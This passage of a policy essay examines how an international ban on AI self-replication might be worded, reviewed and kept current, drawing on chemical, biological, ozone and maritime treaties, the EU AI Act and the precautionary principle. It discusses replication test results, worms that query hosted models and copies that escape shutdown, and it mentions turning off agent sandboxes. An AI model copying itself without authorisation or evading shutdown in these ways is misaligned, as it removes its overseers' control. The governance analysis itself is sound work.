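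Others think the line weakened as the capability approached. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the threat was mature enough to track, and pointed out that the RepliBench results, published the same week, showed models getting close to the capability. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a 2026 essay, describes a general pattern in which a capability arrives and people respond by arguing about definitions. Its evidence on replication is weaker than its conclusion. The essay notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had achieved top scores on most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, so these could no longer rule out a higher level of risk. This shows that the tests had become too easy, not that the model could replicate in the real world.

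The first reading fits 2024 better, and the second fits 2026. Anthropic had promised that once a model reached the checkpoint, it would update its thresholds to consider additional risks. Its July 2026 policy still had no threshold for replication, two months after Palisade's demonstration. This may make little practical difference, since Anthropic already applies its stricter safeguards because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. But *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside review of the 2024 changes, noted that the policy had shifted from containment, which includes stopping a model from copying itself out, to security against theft.

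This history gives critics of early bans some support. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that safety levels defined far in advance would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". The history also weakens an argument made by the organisers of the Global Call, who cite company frameworks, including Anthropic's, as evidence that red lines on AI behaviour are already in operation, because Anthropic's framework no longer contains a red line on replication.

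### Five test cases

A drafter can compare these wordings by asking how each would treat the same five systems.

1. A script copies a model to more servers when many customers are using it.
2. An agent splits up a large task and starts several sub-agents to help.
3. Researchers tell a model to copy itself to another machine in a sealed network.
4. A worm spreads through strangers' computers, but each copy sends its questions to a model that runs elsewhere.
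5. A model writes code and prepares data for training its successor.

A sensible replication ban would permit the first three cases, forbid the worm, and leave the fifth case to a separate rule on self-improvement. The table shows whether each case would count towards the threshold for the two companies.

| Case | IDAIS | Global Call | World Economic Forum | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
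| Script adds servers | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Does not count | Does not count |
| Agent starts sub-agents | Probably forbidden, since nobody assists | Depends on whether approving the task is enough | Probably forbidden | Does not count | Does not count |
| Research replica | Forbidden without human assistance | Copy permitted, but the model itself may be illegal | Depends on whether obeying an order is "autonomous" | Counts | Counts only if it causes severe harm |
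| Worm with a hosted model | Unclear, since the model stays put | Unclear | Unclear | Counts, as one of the sample tasks | Probably excluded as hacking |
| Model helps train successor | Permitted while people approve and assist | Permitted while people authorise it | Permitted, since a successor is not a copy | Does not count | Does not count, but has its own category |

None of the three proposed red lines gets all five cases right. The worm would probably breach other lines on the IDAIS and World Economic Forum lists, which cover cyberattacks and breaking into computers, but a replication ban is badly drafted if it doesn't prohibit a worm on its own.

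Defining "copy" more precisely would not help much, as the second and fourth cases show. When an agent starts a sub-agent, it usually opens another session with a model that is already running, so no model file moves. The worm also leaves the model where it is and copies only a small program. The two cases differ in whether the owners of the computers agreed, but a treaty that defined replication as copying the model's weights would allow both, and one that counted every new running agent as a copy would ban both.

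People already disagree about whether a worm that uses a hosted model counts as self-replicating. In 2023, Anthropic counted a worm of this kind as a sign of replication ability, whereas Gregory Kurtzer did not accept Zhou and Freeman's version as self-replication. A treaty should cover such worms explicitly, because they harm the owner of a hacked television in much the same way wherever the model runs. Investigators may be able to stop this kind of worm by cutting off the hosted model, which is a reason to require the hosting company to do so.

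The fifth case is a reason to take the words "or improve itself" out of a replication ban. Anthropic has tried for two years to define the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. In 2024, it used a measure that combined computing power with better methods and had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' progress in one would mean growth of 35<sup>2</sup>, or roughly 1,000-fold. The company revised a later definition in April 2026 and again in July, after staff asked what would happen if AI tools kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A treaty that ties replication to self-improvement would face the same difficulty, which a ban on replication alone would avoid.

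### How the weapons conventions ban by purpose

Diplomats faced a similar problem with chemical and biological weapons, because many dangerous substances have ordinary uses and nobody could list the ones scientists had yet to discover. They solved it with a general-purpose criterion, which bans substances and devices by purpose instead of listing them.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The convention's schedules list chemicals for inspectors to monitor but do not define what the treaty bans.

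Chlorine, for example, is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, and factories make huge amounts of it for treating water and producing plastics. The treaty allows this, but the same gas counts as a chemical weapon when somebody packs it into a bomb, as attackers did during the war in Syria.

The criterion has also remained applicable as science has advanced. Biologists first put recombinant DNA into bacteria in 1973, a year after governments finished the biological convention. The convention needed no amendment because it covers toxins and agents "whatever their origin or method of production", and in 1986 the parties confirmed that this included artificially created ones. It would also cover mirror bacteria if a state made them as weapons. The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret, were not on the chemical schedules when attackers used one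 in Salisbury, England, in 2018. They still counted as chemical weapons, and governments added them to the schedules the following year.

A durable definition does not guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which it could pass off as civilian research because the treaty had no inspectors. Governments can also stretch a permitted purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The convention's parties did not decide until 2021, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that the law enforcement exception does not cover spraying such drugs into the air.

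### Can "without human authorisation" do the same work?

A rule about authorisation, like one about purpose, should age well because it does not depend on the method used. It would cover any kind of AI system and any way of copying. But the two rules differ in what approval can make legal. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the permitted purposes, so no official can make a nerve gas attack legal by approving it. A replication ban that requires only "human authorisation" would not cover a worm released by a criminal, because the criminal has authorised it.

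The treaty therefore has to specify whose permission counts. Requiring permission from each computer's owner would cover the worm, but an agent could still expand by renting servers from a willing cloud company. The treaty must therefore also require that someone responsible for the agent has agreed to its expansion.

That agreement has to be specific. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* points out that users of one popular coding agent can turn off its approval prompts and its sandbox with a single option. If such a blanket permission counted as authorisation, almost any later copying would be legal. The chemical convention's phrase "types and quantities" suggests requiring limits that match a stated purpose. Four copies on rented machines fit a research project like Palisade's, but hidden copies on strangers' television boxes fit no legitimate purpose.

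The IDAIS and World Economic Forum texts prohibit actions by AI systems, but governments can only punish people and companies, so the ban should also be worded to bind people. Karl von Wendt, who wrote an early essay on red lines, similarly said in the discussion of *Smokey* that a red line should describe something a human should not do rather than an event that should not happen.

A possible wording, then, is: *Nobody may run an AI system in a way that lets it start AI agents on a computer without the owner's permission, or beyond limits on number, place and time that a responsible person has set for a lawful purpose.*

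The script, the sub-agents and the research replica would be legal within their limits. The worm would be illegal wherever its model ran and whoever had approved it. The rule would not cover the model that helps train its successor. The word "lets" still needs a clearer definition, since a court would have to decide how much care an operator must take when an agent finds an unexpected way out. Intelligence agencies might also object to the requirement for the owner's permission, and an exception for them would reopen much of the gap.

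### Capability, conduct or outcome?

That wording restricts conduct, as the World Economic Forum group's does. Drafters could instead ban a capability, as the Beijing scientists did, or an outcome, such as copies that nobody can find and shut down.

A ban on capability is the easiest to test before release, because an evaluator can give the model a set of tasks and count its successes. It is also likely to age worst, because replication depends largely on ordinary software skill. As models improve, the ban will cover more and more products that people use for other things. A strict reading of the IDAIS text would already ban Qwen3.6-27B, the model in Palisade's chain of copies.

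A critic objected in an online discussion that scores on replication tests rise gradually, with no natural cutoff. An organiser of the Global Call conceded that red lines on AI behaviour have a problematic grey area, but compared them to limits on accident risk in aviation and nuclear power, where regulators could have chosen a number ten times higher or lower but everyone benefits from having one. The comparison works well for a threshold that triggers extra safeguards, since a company whose model scores just above it only has to spend more on security. It is less convincing for a ban, where allowing a model ten attempts at a test instead of five could decide whether it is legal.

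A ban on conduct lasts longer because its meaning does not change as models become more capable. Investigators can check afterwards whether it was broken, using records of what an agent did and what its operator had permitted. Checking in advance is harder, since a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. The World Economic Forum group would therefore combine penalties with duties that apply before release, such as a documented argument that the system is safe, and built-in safeguards in case that argument is wrong.

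A ban on outcomes would probably last longest, because a copy that nobody can shut down is dangerous whatever technology produced it. But it is also the least useful for prevention, because an inspector can prove a violation only after the copies are out of control.

The chemical convention suggests a way to combine these rules. Its main text bans weapons by purpose, and its schedules list the chemicals that inspectors should watch most closely. An AI treaty could ban unauthorised spread in its main text and put capability tests in an annex. A model that the tests showed could replicate would remain legal, but its developer would have to secure the weights, keep records of where copies run and show that it could shut them down. Engineers could then argue about the number of attempts or the difficulty of the tasks without reopening the ban, if the treaty has a quick way to change the annex.

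Published weights are the largest remaining problem, because a developer that has released them cannot perform those duties. The annex would have to set the level of replication ability that makes a model too risky to publish, and companies that release open models would fight hardest over that level.

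## Can review clauses and expiry dates keep a ban current?

Putting the capability tests in an annex helps only if governments can change the annex faster than the technology makes it outdated. Governments have used several methods to keep treaties on weapons, pollution and shipping up to date. These methods differ most in how many governments have to agree and in what happens when they don't.

### Review conferences

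The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has the best-known review conference. Its parties meet every five years and try to agree by consensus on a final document about how the treaty is working. The document can set priorities but cannot change the treaty. The parties have never passed an amendment, which would need the support of most of them, including all five recognised nuclear powers, and would bind only the states that ratified it.

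The 2026 conference brought diplomats from 130 states to New York for four weeks. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning attacks on its nuclear sites. On 22 May, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, dropped the eight-page draft without putting it forward for adoption. He called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

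Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue deadlocked the 2015 review conference and a different regional issue deadlocked the 2022 one. The 2015 dispute was about a plan for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 dispute was about a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation. Neither dispute was about whether the treaty's rules still suited the technology. If an AI treaty used the same procedure, a quarrel over a border or a trade embargo could stop the parties from updating a definition that nobody disputed. The NPT's obligations remain in force after a failed conference, so a deadlock freezes the rules but does not remove them.

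The Biological Weapons Convention's conferences have done more to keep the text current. They must consider new scientific developments, and the parties have used them to agree on how to interpret the text without amending it. The convention's main article bans developing and keeping biological weapons but does not mention using them, and in 1996 the parties declared that it effectively bans use as well. But agreeing on an interpretation also requires consensus. On the last day of a conference in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the group that was negotiating inspections. The parties suspended the meeting for a year and never agreed on a final declaration.

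The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its parties decide by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. They used one in 2021 to settle the dispute over spraying anaesthetics. Yet the convention's review conferences in 2018 and 2023 both ended without an agreed final report, mainly because of disputes over chemical attacks blamed on Syria and Russia. Majority voting helps settle specific questions, but delegates are reluctant to use it to adopt a general statement meant to represent all parties.

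### How the ozone treaty tightened its own limits

An adjustment procedure allows changes to a treaty's technical terms that bind the parties without fresh ratification. The most successful one is in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Protocol's procedure has four steps.

1. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years.
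2. A government proposes a change, and the secretariat sends it to all the parties at least six months before they meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, according to the text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. An amendment reproduced by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, also requires a majority among developing countries and a majority among the rest.
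4. The change binds every party six months after the UN sends out formal notice of it. A government that dislikes the change can escape it only by leaving the treaty.

In 1995, for example, the parties lowered a figure in the formula that caps HCFCs, a group of substitute chemicals, from 3.1 to 2.8. The decision, reproduced in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, cites the experts' assessments as its basis. The parties adopted it on 7 December 1995, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gave 5 August 1996 as the date it would take effect. That was eight months after adoption and at least 14 months after the original proposal.

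The parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened it over time. The 1987 text required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. A government that thought the science in 1987 was too uncertain for a complete ban could accept a partial one, knowing that the parties would revise it as evidence arrived.

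The procedure covers only chemicals already on the treaty's lists. To control a new one, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. The parties used both methods at one meeting in September 1997. The adjustments took effect six months after the UN notice (copy at the University of Oregon), but the amendment did not take effect until November 1999. The United States took six years to ratify the 2016 amendment on HFCs, another group of coolants.

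An AI treaty with the same division could allow quick changes to the pass mark in a replication test, but adding recursive self-improvement to the list of restricted capabilities would be slow. Critics of early bans should like the slow process, because it stops a narrow agreement from growing into a broad one without each government's consent.

Quick changes to a treaty also raise a constitutional problem. In 2006, an American appeals court refused to treat a later decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, on exemptions for a pesticide, as binding law. It did so partly because letting an international body make American law would raise serious constitutional questions. The decision was not a formal adjustment, which the protocol expressly allows. An AI treaty would therefore have to state clearly, before legislatures ratify it, which terms the parties may change later.

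The ozone limits were also easier to tighten because a few companies made most of the CFCs and were developing substitutes they could sell instead. A company that had built its business on automated AI research would have no similar reason to welcome a tighter limit.

### When silence counts as consent

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can approve changes to its schedules of monitored chemicals by not objecting to them. A government sends a proposal to the head of the convention's organisation, who evaluates it within 60 days. The Executive Council, a committee of 41 governments, then makes a recommendation. If the council favours the change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the proposal goes to the next annual conference, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote. Approved changes normally bind all parties 180 days after formal notice.

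The Novichok nerve agents were the first real test. In October 2018, seven months after the attack in Salisbury, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals to the convention's schedules. Russia, which denied responsibility for the attack, made its own proposal. The parties approved both sets of additions by consensus at their annual conference on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal. They were the first additions to the schedules since the convention came into force in 1997.

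The twenty-month delay was tolerable because the convention's general-purpose criterion had already made Novichoks illegal as weapons. Adding them to the annex gave inspectors specific chemicals to count. If an AI treaty relied on its annex to define what was forbidden, a new capability would remain legal throughout a similar delay.

The 1960 convention on safety at sea required two-thirds of its parties to accept an amendment in writing before it took effect. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none came into force, mostly because too few governments got round to accepting them. The 1974 convention treats silence as acceptance. A technical amendment adopted by two-thirds of the governments voting takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A government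 that objects is not bound by the amendment.

Treaty amendments can take effect quickly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and the rules took effect in July 2004. Amending the convention that contains these rules became so easy that shipowners complained they could not keep up, and governments now normally bring amendments into force every four years.

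Tacit acceptance works best when most governments are indifferent. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization were due to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions under a similar procedure. The United States strongly opposed it, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. A state that knows its silence will count as consent has a reason to fight a measure before the vote to adopt it. An opt-out would also be more dangerous for AI than for ship safety, because one country that allowed unauthorised replication could export the copies.

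| Procedure | Who decides | Speed | Can a government opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT review conference | All parties, by consensus | Every five years | The final document does not change the treaty |
| Montreal adjustment | Two-thirds, if consensus fails, with majorities in both groups of countries | About 14 months from proposal | No |
| Montreal amendment of 1997 | The parties, then each government by ratification | 26 months from adoption | Yes, by not ratifying |
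| Chemical schedules | All parties by silence, or two-thirds at a conference | 20 months for Novichoks | No |
| Technical rules on ship safety | Two-thirds, unless enough governments object | At least 18 months from adoption | Yes, by objecting |

### The EU's yearly review of banned AI practices

The European Union's AI Act has the closest existing equivalent to a review clause for AI red lines. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must assess once a year whether the list of prohibited practices needs amending. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the amendments of July 2026 left this duty in place. Changing the list requires a new law, which the Commission can propose but only the European Parliament and the member states can adopt.

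The Act gives the Commission more power over other provisions, including the computing threshold for general-purpose models. It can change these by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council, where the member states vote, objects within a few months. These powers last for five years from August 2024, according to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, and renew automatically unless either institution objects. The Commission must review the bans for as long as it holds these powers.

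The first yearly review appeared on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act came into force. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) draws on talks with member states, 547 responses to a consultation, and 3,791 incidents in a database of AI harms. Most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the bans. They reasoned that the bans had applied only since February 2025 and that there was little practical experience to judge them by, an argument that resembles the prematurity objection.

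The review would have been nearly useless for a capability that had not yet caused harm, because the Commission excluded incidents it considered hypothetical and used data only up to 31 May 2025, a year before it published the review. One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure, which is probably the closest anyone came to proposing a replication ban. The Commission thought existing EU laws covered the risk and marked it for further monitoring.

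The review did find one gap. The Act did not prohibit AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The EU has since banned them, but not because of the review. Negotiators had agreed on the ban on 7 May, 13 days before the Commission sent out its findings, as part of a bill meant mainly to simplify the Act. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Ireland had supported using the bill this way, while Finland objected that new prohibitions could delay the rest of it. The Parliament voted for the bill in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

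The EU was able to add a ban about a year after the bill's publication because a suitable bill was already in progress and the public was angry about a visible harm. But legislators who reopen a law to strengthen one part can weaken another. The same bill postponed the duties on high-risk systems by 16 months for one group and 12 for another, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

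### Do rules with expiry dates expire?

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. The balloon declaration of 1899 had one and lapsed, but many temporary laws have become permanent.

Within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974, Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which was to expire after six months. Governments kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took effect in 2001. In the United States, Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date at the end of 2005. In 2006, it made 14 of them permanent, and it kept renewing the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed during a dispute over new conditions.

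By contrast, the American ban on certain semi-automatic rifles, called assault weapons, lapsed even though a majority of the Senate had voted to extend it. Congress passed the ban in 1994 for ten years. In March 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension to another gun bill, but that bill then failed. The House of Representatives never voted on an extension, and the ban expired that September.

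Texas uses expiry dates more systematically. Since 1977, most state agencies there have faced abolition about every 12 years unless the legislature votes to keep them. The state has abolished or merged more than 90, but the legislature renews most agencies after changing how they work. The deadline is useful mainly because it forces legislators to review agencies they would otherwise ignore.

These cases suggest that the better-organised side usually wins, though they do not give a general rate of renewal. Police and intelligence agencies wanted to keep their powers and were present at every renewal debate. The rifle ban restricted an organised group, while the people it was meant to protect were scattered and mostly unaware of the deadline. An AI red line would be more like the rifle ban, because developers would know the expiry date but nobody could identify the people the ban had saved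 from disaster.

Expiry dates have also had mixed results in arms control. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of the parties had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995, they chose an indefinite extension. In return, states without nuclear weapons received promises that included stronger reviews and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Those states then had no renewal vote left to bargain with, and the unfulfilled Middle East promise was one reason the 2015 review conference ended without agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension. The two governments used it in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

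### Rules that move in only one direction

A ban can also outlast its reasons because too many governments have to agree to end it. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero. It promised a comprehensive assessment of whale populations by 1990, after which governments would consider other limits. Its scientific committee developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales could be killed without endangering a population. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest in 1993. The commission accepted the method in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial limit.

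Ending the pause on commercial whaling requires a three-quarters majority in the International Whaling Commission, and many member governments now oppose whaling regardless of how many whales there are. Japan's last attempt to resume commercial whaling failed in 2018 by 41 votes to 27, and Japan left the commission the next year. Norway formally objected in 1982, so the pause never bound it. People who think whaling is wrong have no reason to regret this, but a critic of AI red lines can reasonably cite it as a pause that governments presented as temporary and scientific and then kept for other reasons.

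The coalition of September 2026 wants a conditional limit on recursive self-improvement that has this problem, because its text does not specify a safety test or the majority needed to declare that test passed.

Some trade agreements have the opposite bias. They contain a ratchet clause, under which a government that relaxes certain restrictions on foreign companies may not tighten them again. The clause gives investors certainty but makes it risky for governments to experiment, since they cannot undo a mistake. An AI treaty that let the parties remove models from the strictest controls but never return them would have the same defect. The Montreal procedure avoids most of these difficulties because the same majority can propose any new figure for a listed chemical, although in practice the parties have nearly always tightened the limits.

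### How far behind would the reviews be?

In Palisade's replication test, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% across Claude Opus models released over nine months. The interval between NPT review conferences is five years, more than six times as long. Even an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol takes effect at least 14 months after it is proposed.

The EU's yearly review missed this change. Its incident data ended in the month Anthropic released the first of those models, and the Commission published its findings three months after the last one came out. A yearly duty to review is therefore not enough unless the reviewers use recent data and look at test results as well as recorded harm.

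In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026), an engineering professor at Vanderbilt University, expects that any AI standard agreed today will need revisiting "within a year or two". This is a concession, because Fauchet supports global limits. But the estimate fits the test levels in an annex better than it fits a ban on conduct, which would need revising less often.

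Computing thresholds age in a way that can be calculated. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, a limit of *C* operations would have to fall after *t* months to

*C* × 2<sup>−*t*/8</sup>

to allow only models of the same ability. After two years, it would be an eighth of the original figure. After five years, it would be less than a hundredth, so a limit that waited for a five-yearly conference would permit far more capable models than its drafters intended.

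### Designs for an AI agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes prohibiting training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requiring approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The parties could change both figures after the agreement took effect. The Executive Council governing the agreement would initially include only the United States and China, because rules are easier to change when few governments have to agree.

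This would be much faster than a conference of 130 states, but the other countries would have to accept limits that two rivals could rewrite, and the two rivals could still block each other. Scher and colleagues set the upper limit below the computation used for some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, because they consider a threshold that is too high far more dangerous than one that is too low. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Someone who doubts the danger would want to know how the halt could end if those doubts proved correct.

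A treaty could also make the timing of reviews depend on evidence. The national leaders who appealed for control of AI in September 2026 wanted an institution that could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The EU has part of such a system. Its scientific panel can send a formal alert when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, and the Commission may then investigate. But the panel's alerts concern particular models and do not require anyone to reconsider the list of bans. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, writes yearly reports, but governments do not have to act on them.

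An alert would be useful for a red line only if it started a process that governments could not quietly drop. For example, the treaty could require the parties to vote within 90 days once the panel found that a model had replicated against defended computers. It should also let the panel trigger a review that might loosen the rules, for instance if contained tests showed that ordinary security software reliably stopped the copies. The duty to vote matters because a body can ask for scientific advice, receive it and then not use it, as the whaling commission did.

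American drug law offers a model for the interval before that vote. When a new drug poses an imminent hazard, the government can ban it by a temporary order after 30 days' notice. The order lasts two years and can be extended once, for up to a year, while officials gather evidence for a permanent decision. This lets the government act quickly without legislators having to predict every drug. But repeated extensions can turn a temporary ban into a permanent one. In 2018, the government used a temporary order to ban a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl, and Congress kept extending it before making the ban permanent in 2025.

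### Lapse or continue?

The parties to a treaty also have to decide what happens if a review ends in deadlock, and this may matter more than how often they meet. A ban that lapses unless renewed favors the states that want to end it, because they only have to prevent agreement, and a ban that continues unless repealed favors the states that want to keep it for the same reason. Under a consensus rule, a single government could block the renewal or the repeal.

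Lapse protects critics against a mistake, because supporters have to return with evidence and a ban based on a failed forecast will end even if nobody tries to repeal it. It may also persuade hesitant governments to sign, as it did in 1899. Supporters gain an early agreement but have to win every renewal. Short cycles therefore make a ban fragile when combined with lapse, although they keep it current. If each vote had a 90% chance of success, independent of the others, a ban renewed every year would have a 35% chance of lasting ten years (0.9<sup>10</sup>). One renewed every five years would have an 81% chance of surviving two votes.

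Keeping a ban in force by default protects its supporters from losing it to a single bad vote or a holdout with an unrelated grievance. That protection matters most for replication, because copies that spread during a lapse might be impossible to recall. Critics get only a promise that somebody will review the evidence, and the whaling pause suggests that such a promise may be worth little. They could reasonably ask for a threshold below three-quarters to end the ban, and for a guaranteed right to do research in sealed networks so that the next review has evidence to examine.

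The parties could choose different defaults for different parts of the treaty. The rule against unauthorised spread could continue until two-thirds of them voted to end it, since it is unlikely to become outdated and places little burden on developers. The test levels in the annex could expire every year. If the parties failed to agree on new ones, each developer would have to convince an inspector that its model was safe to release. Companies would then want the parties to update the annex on time, which they would not if a deadlock freed them from the tests. But inspectors would need a clear standard for these decisions. Without one, a government could block the update to stop its rivals' products.

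The case for an expiry date is stronger for a limit on recursive self-improvement, because both the definition of recursive self-improvement and its danger are less settled. A limit that expired after two or three years would give researchers time to improve the tests, but the companies with the most to gain from its expiry would also have the best evidence about whether it was still needed.

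## Does international law's precautionary approach justify banning unproven harms?

Developers who want a limit on AI to lapse, or never to take effect, can argue that nobody has proved the harm it would prevent. Polluters made the same argument for decades, and governments answered with the precautionary approach, which holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. This is a good reply to the demand for proof, but the approach rarely requires a ban, and lawyers disagree about whether a principle developed for rivers and fisheries also covers software.

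### The wording of Principle 15

Lawyers most often cite the version of the precautionary approach in Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a UN conference in June 1992. The Declaration is not binding, but many later treaties repeat the principle's wording.

The principle applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage", so a government that fears serious harm need not show that it would be permanent. An escaped AI replicator might count as irreversible even if each copy did little damage, because defenders may never find every copy.

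When a threat is that serious, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone measures against it. The word "full" implies that some evidence already exists. The rule removes only one reason for delay. A government can still reject a measure because it would not work or because rivals would cheat, so much of McBride and Thierer's case against AI treaties still stands, as does the argument from definition. But the principle directly contradicts the law professor John McGinnis, who wants governments to postpone regulation of AI's existential risks until regulators "enjoy greater knowledge". Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) quote him as a typical opponent in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*.

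The measures must be "cost-effective", which is easier to show than that their benefits exceed their costs. A measure is cost-effective if no cheaper one gives the same protection, the test McEvoy used to compare ways of reducing exposure to lead. The French text of the Declaration omits cost and refers only to *mesures effectives* (measures that work). A replication ban that allowed sealed tests would fare well under the English standard, but one that also covered ordinary tools for moving software would fare badly, because a narrower ban would give the same protection at lower cost.

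Finally, states must apply the approach "according to their capabilities". The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, explained in a 2025 opinion on climate change that states with more money and expertise and better-developed institutions must do more to prevent environmental harm. If the same rule covered AI, the heaviest duties would fall on the United States and China, which have the leading developers. Neither country signed even the mild Paris declaration of November 2026.

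### Weak and strong versions

Weak versions of the precautionary principle remove an excuse for inaction or permit a government to act. Strong versions require it to act, or require anyone who wants to do something risky to prove that it is safe.

| Version | What follows from a serious but unproven threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No excuse | Governments may not cite uncertainty as a reason for delay | Rio Declaration (1992) |
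| Permission | Governments may restrict the activity for the time being | World Trade Organization agreement on food safety (1994) |
| Duty of care | Governments must take appropriate measures | Seabed chamber's opinion (2011) |
| Reversed burden of proof | The activity may not go ahead until people understand its effects | World Charter for Nature (1982) |

The World Charter for Nature is a non-binding resolution of the UN General Assembly, and the United States cast the only vote against it. The judge Christopher Weeramantry gave a good argument for reversing the burden of proof in 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen a case about French nuclear tests. He reasoned that whoever creates a danger usually holds most of the information about it, so it is logical to ask them for the proof.

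Druzin and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI developers, who know more about their models than any regulator does. The proposal would keep AI products off the market until people fully understood the potential harms, including any threat to human survival. In practice, this would ban nearly all of today's large language models, as would the burden of proof proposed on the OECD's website. Druzin and colleagues concede that the reversed burden does not yet have enough international support.

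### What tribunals have done with it

States have rarely won a case by relying on precaution alone. In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) considered a challenge by the United States and Canada to a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In the passages Druzin and colleagues quote, the judges thought that the precautionary principle "still awaits authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. They also held that it could not by itself change how they read the trade agreement, which required a risk assessment.

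The judges accepted that a government could rely in good faith on a minority of respected scientists. But the European ban failed because the studies behind it dealt with the general dangers of the hormones, not with the residues in meat from treated cattle. Europe kept the ban despite the ruling and the trade retaliation that followed.

A general fear of uncontrollable machines would have the same weakness as those studies. Palisade's experiments are better evidence because they tested the process a replication ban would cover, although only against easy targets.

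The WTO's food safety agreement lets a government restrict a product provisionally when the evidence is insufficient. The government must then look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. A limit on recursive self-improvement that expired after two or three years would follow the same pattern.

In 2006, a WTO panel ruled that the European Union had acted unlawfully by delaying decisions on genetically modified crops, none of which it had approved for about four years. The panel did not consider whether the crops were safe. It also declined to decide whether the precautionary principle was part of general international law, because the debate was "still ongoing". Under the ruling, regulators could reject a crop after assessing its risks, but they could not use caution as a reason never to decide. Critics of AI red lines could fairly cite this ruling against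 a pause that has no test for when it should end.

Argentina tried to use the strong version at the ICJ in *Pulp Mills* (2010), arguing that Uruguay had to prove that a pulp mill on its side of a shared river was harmless. The judges said a precautionary approach might help them interpret the river treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. They found that Uruguay had failed to consult Argentina properly, but the mill stayed open.

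The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has been more receptive to precaution. In 1999, it ordered urgent measures restricting Japan's experimental fishing programme, even though it could not settle a scientific dispute about the stock of southern bluefin tuna. Two years later, Ireland asked it to stop a British plant from making nuclear fuel near the Irish Sea. The judges held that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to exchange information about the risks, but they let the plant start operating.

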